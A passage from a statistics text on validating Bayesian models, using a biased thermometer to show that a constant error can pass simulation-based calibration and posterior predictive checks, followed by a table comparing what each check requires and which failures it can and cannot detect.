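The analyst cannot detect some errors from such data. Suppose the thermometer always reads half a degree too high. After 100 readings, she can still predict further readings in that room almost perfectly. Her program passes SBC and her model passes the posterior predictive check, but her 95% interval almost never contains the room's temperature. Across many rooms, the readings would average half a degree above what her prior implies, but the rooms could equally be warmer than she assumed. To find out which, she needs independent evidence of the temperature, such as readings from a second instrument.

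| Check | What it needs | Failures it can detect | Failures it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLL gap, PIT values or coverage with known truths | True values in real cases like those of interest | Wrong prior, likelihood or computation | Errors that cancel between cases; a belief that ignores the data |
| NLL on new data | New observations from the same source | Predictions that do not match the source | Wrong posterior width when data are plentiful; constant bias |
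| Posterior predictive check | The observed data and simulations from the posterior | Features of the data that the model cannot reproduce | Constant bias; misfit that the posterior has absorbed |
| SBC, ranking parameters | A simulator and many runs of the program | Posteriors that are biased, too narrow or too wide on average | A program that ignores the data; wrong correlations; misfit to the world |
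| SBC, also ranking the log-likelihood | The same, plus a likelihood that can be evaluated | Also ignored data and wrong correlations | Some errors in the prior; small errors; misfit to the world |
| Posterior SBC | The observed data, a simulator and many runs | Computation that fails near the observed data | A wrongly programmed prior; some posteriors that are too narrow; misfit to the world |
| Estimated coverage at the observed data | A simulator and many runs | An approximate credible set with the wrong probability under the model | Misfit to the world |
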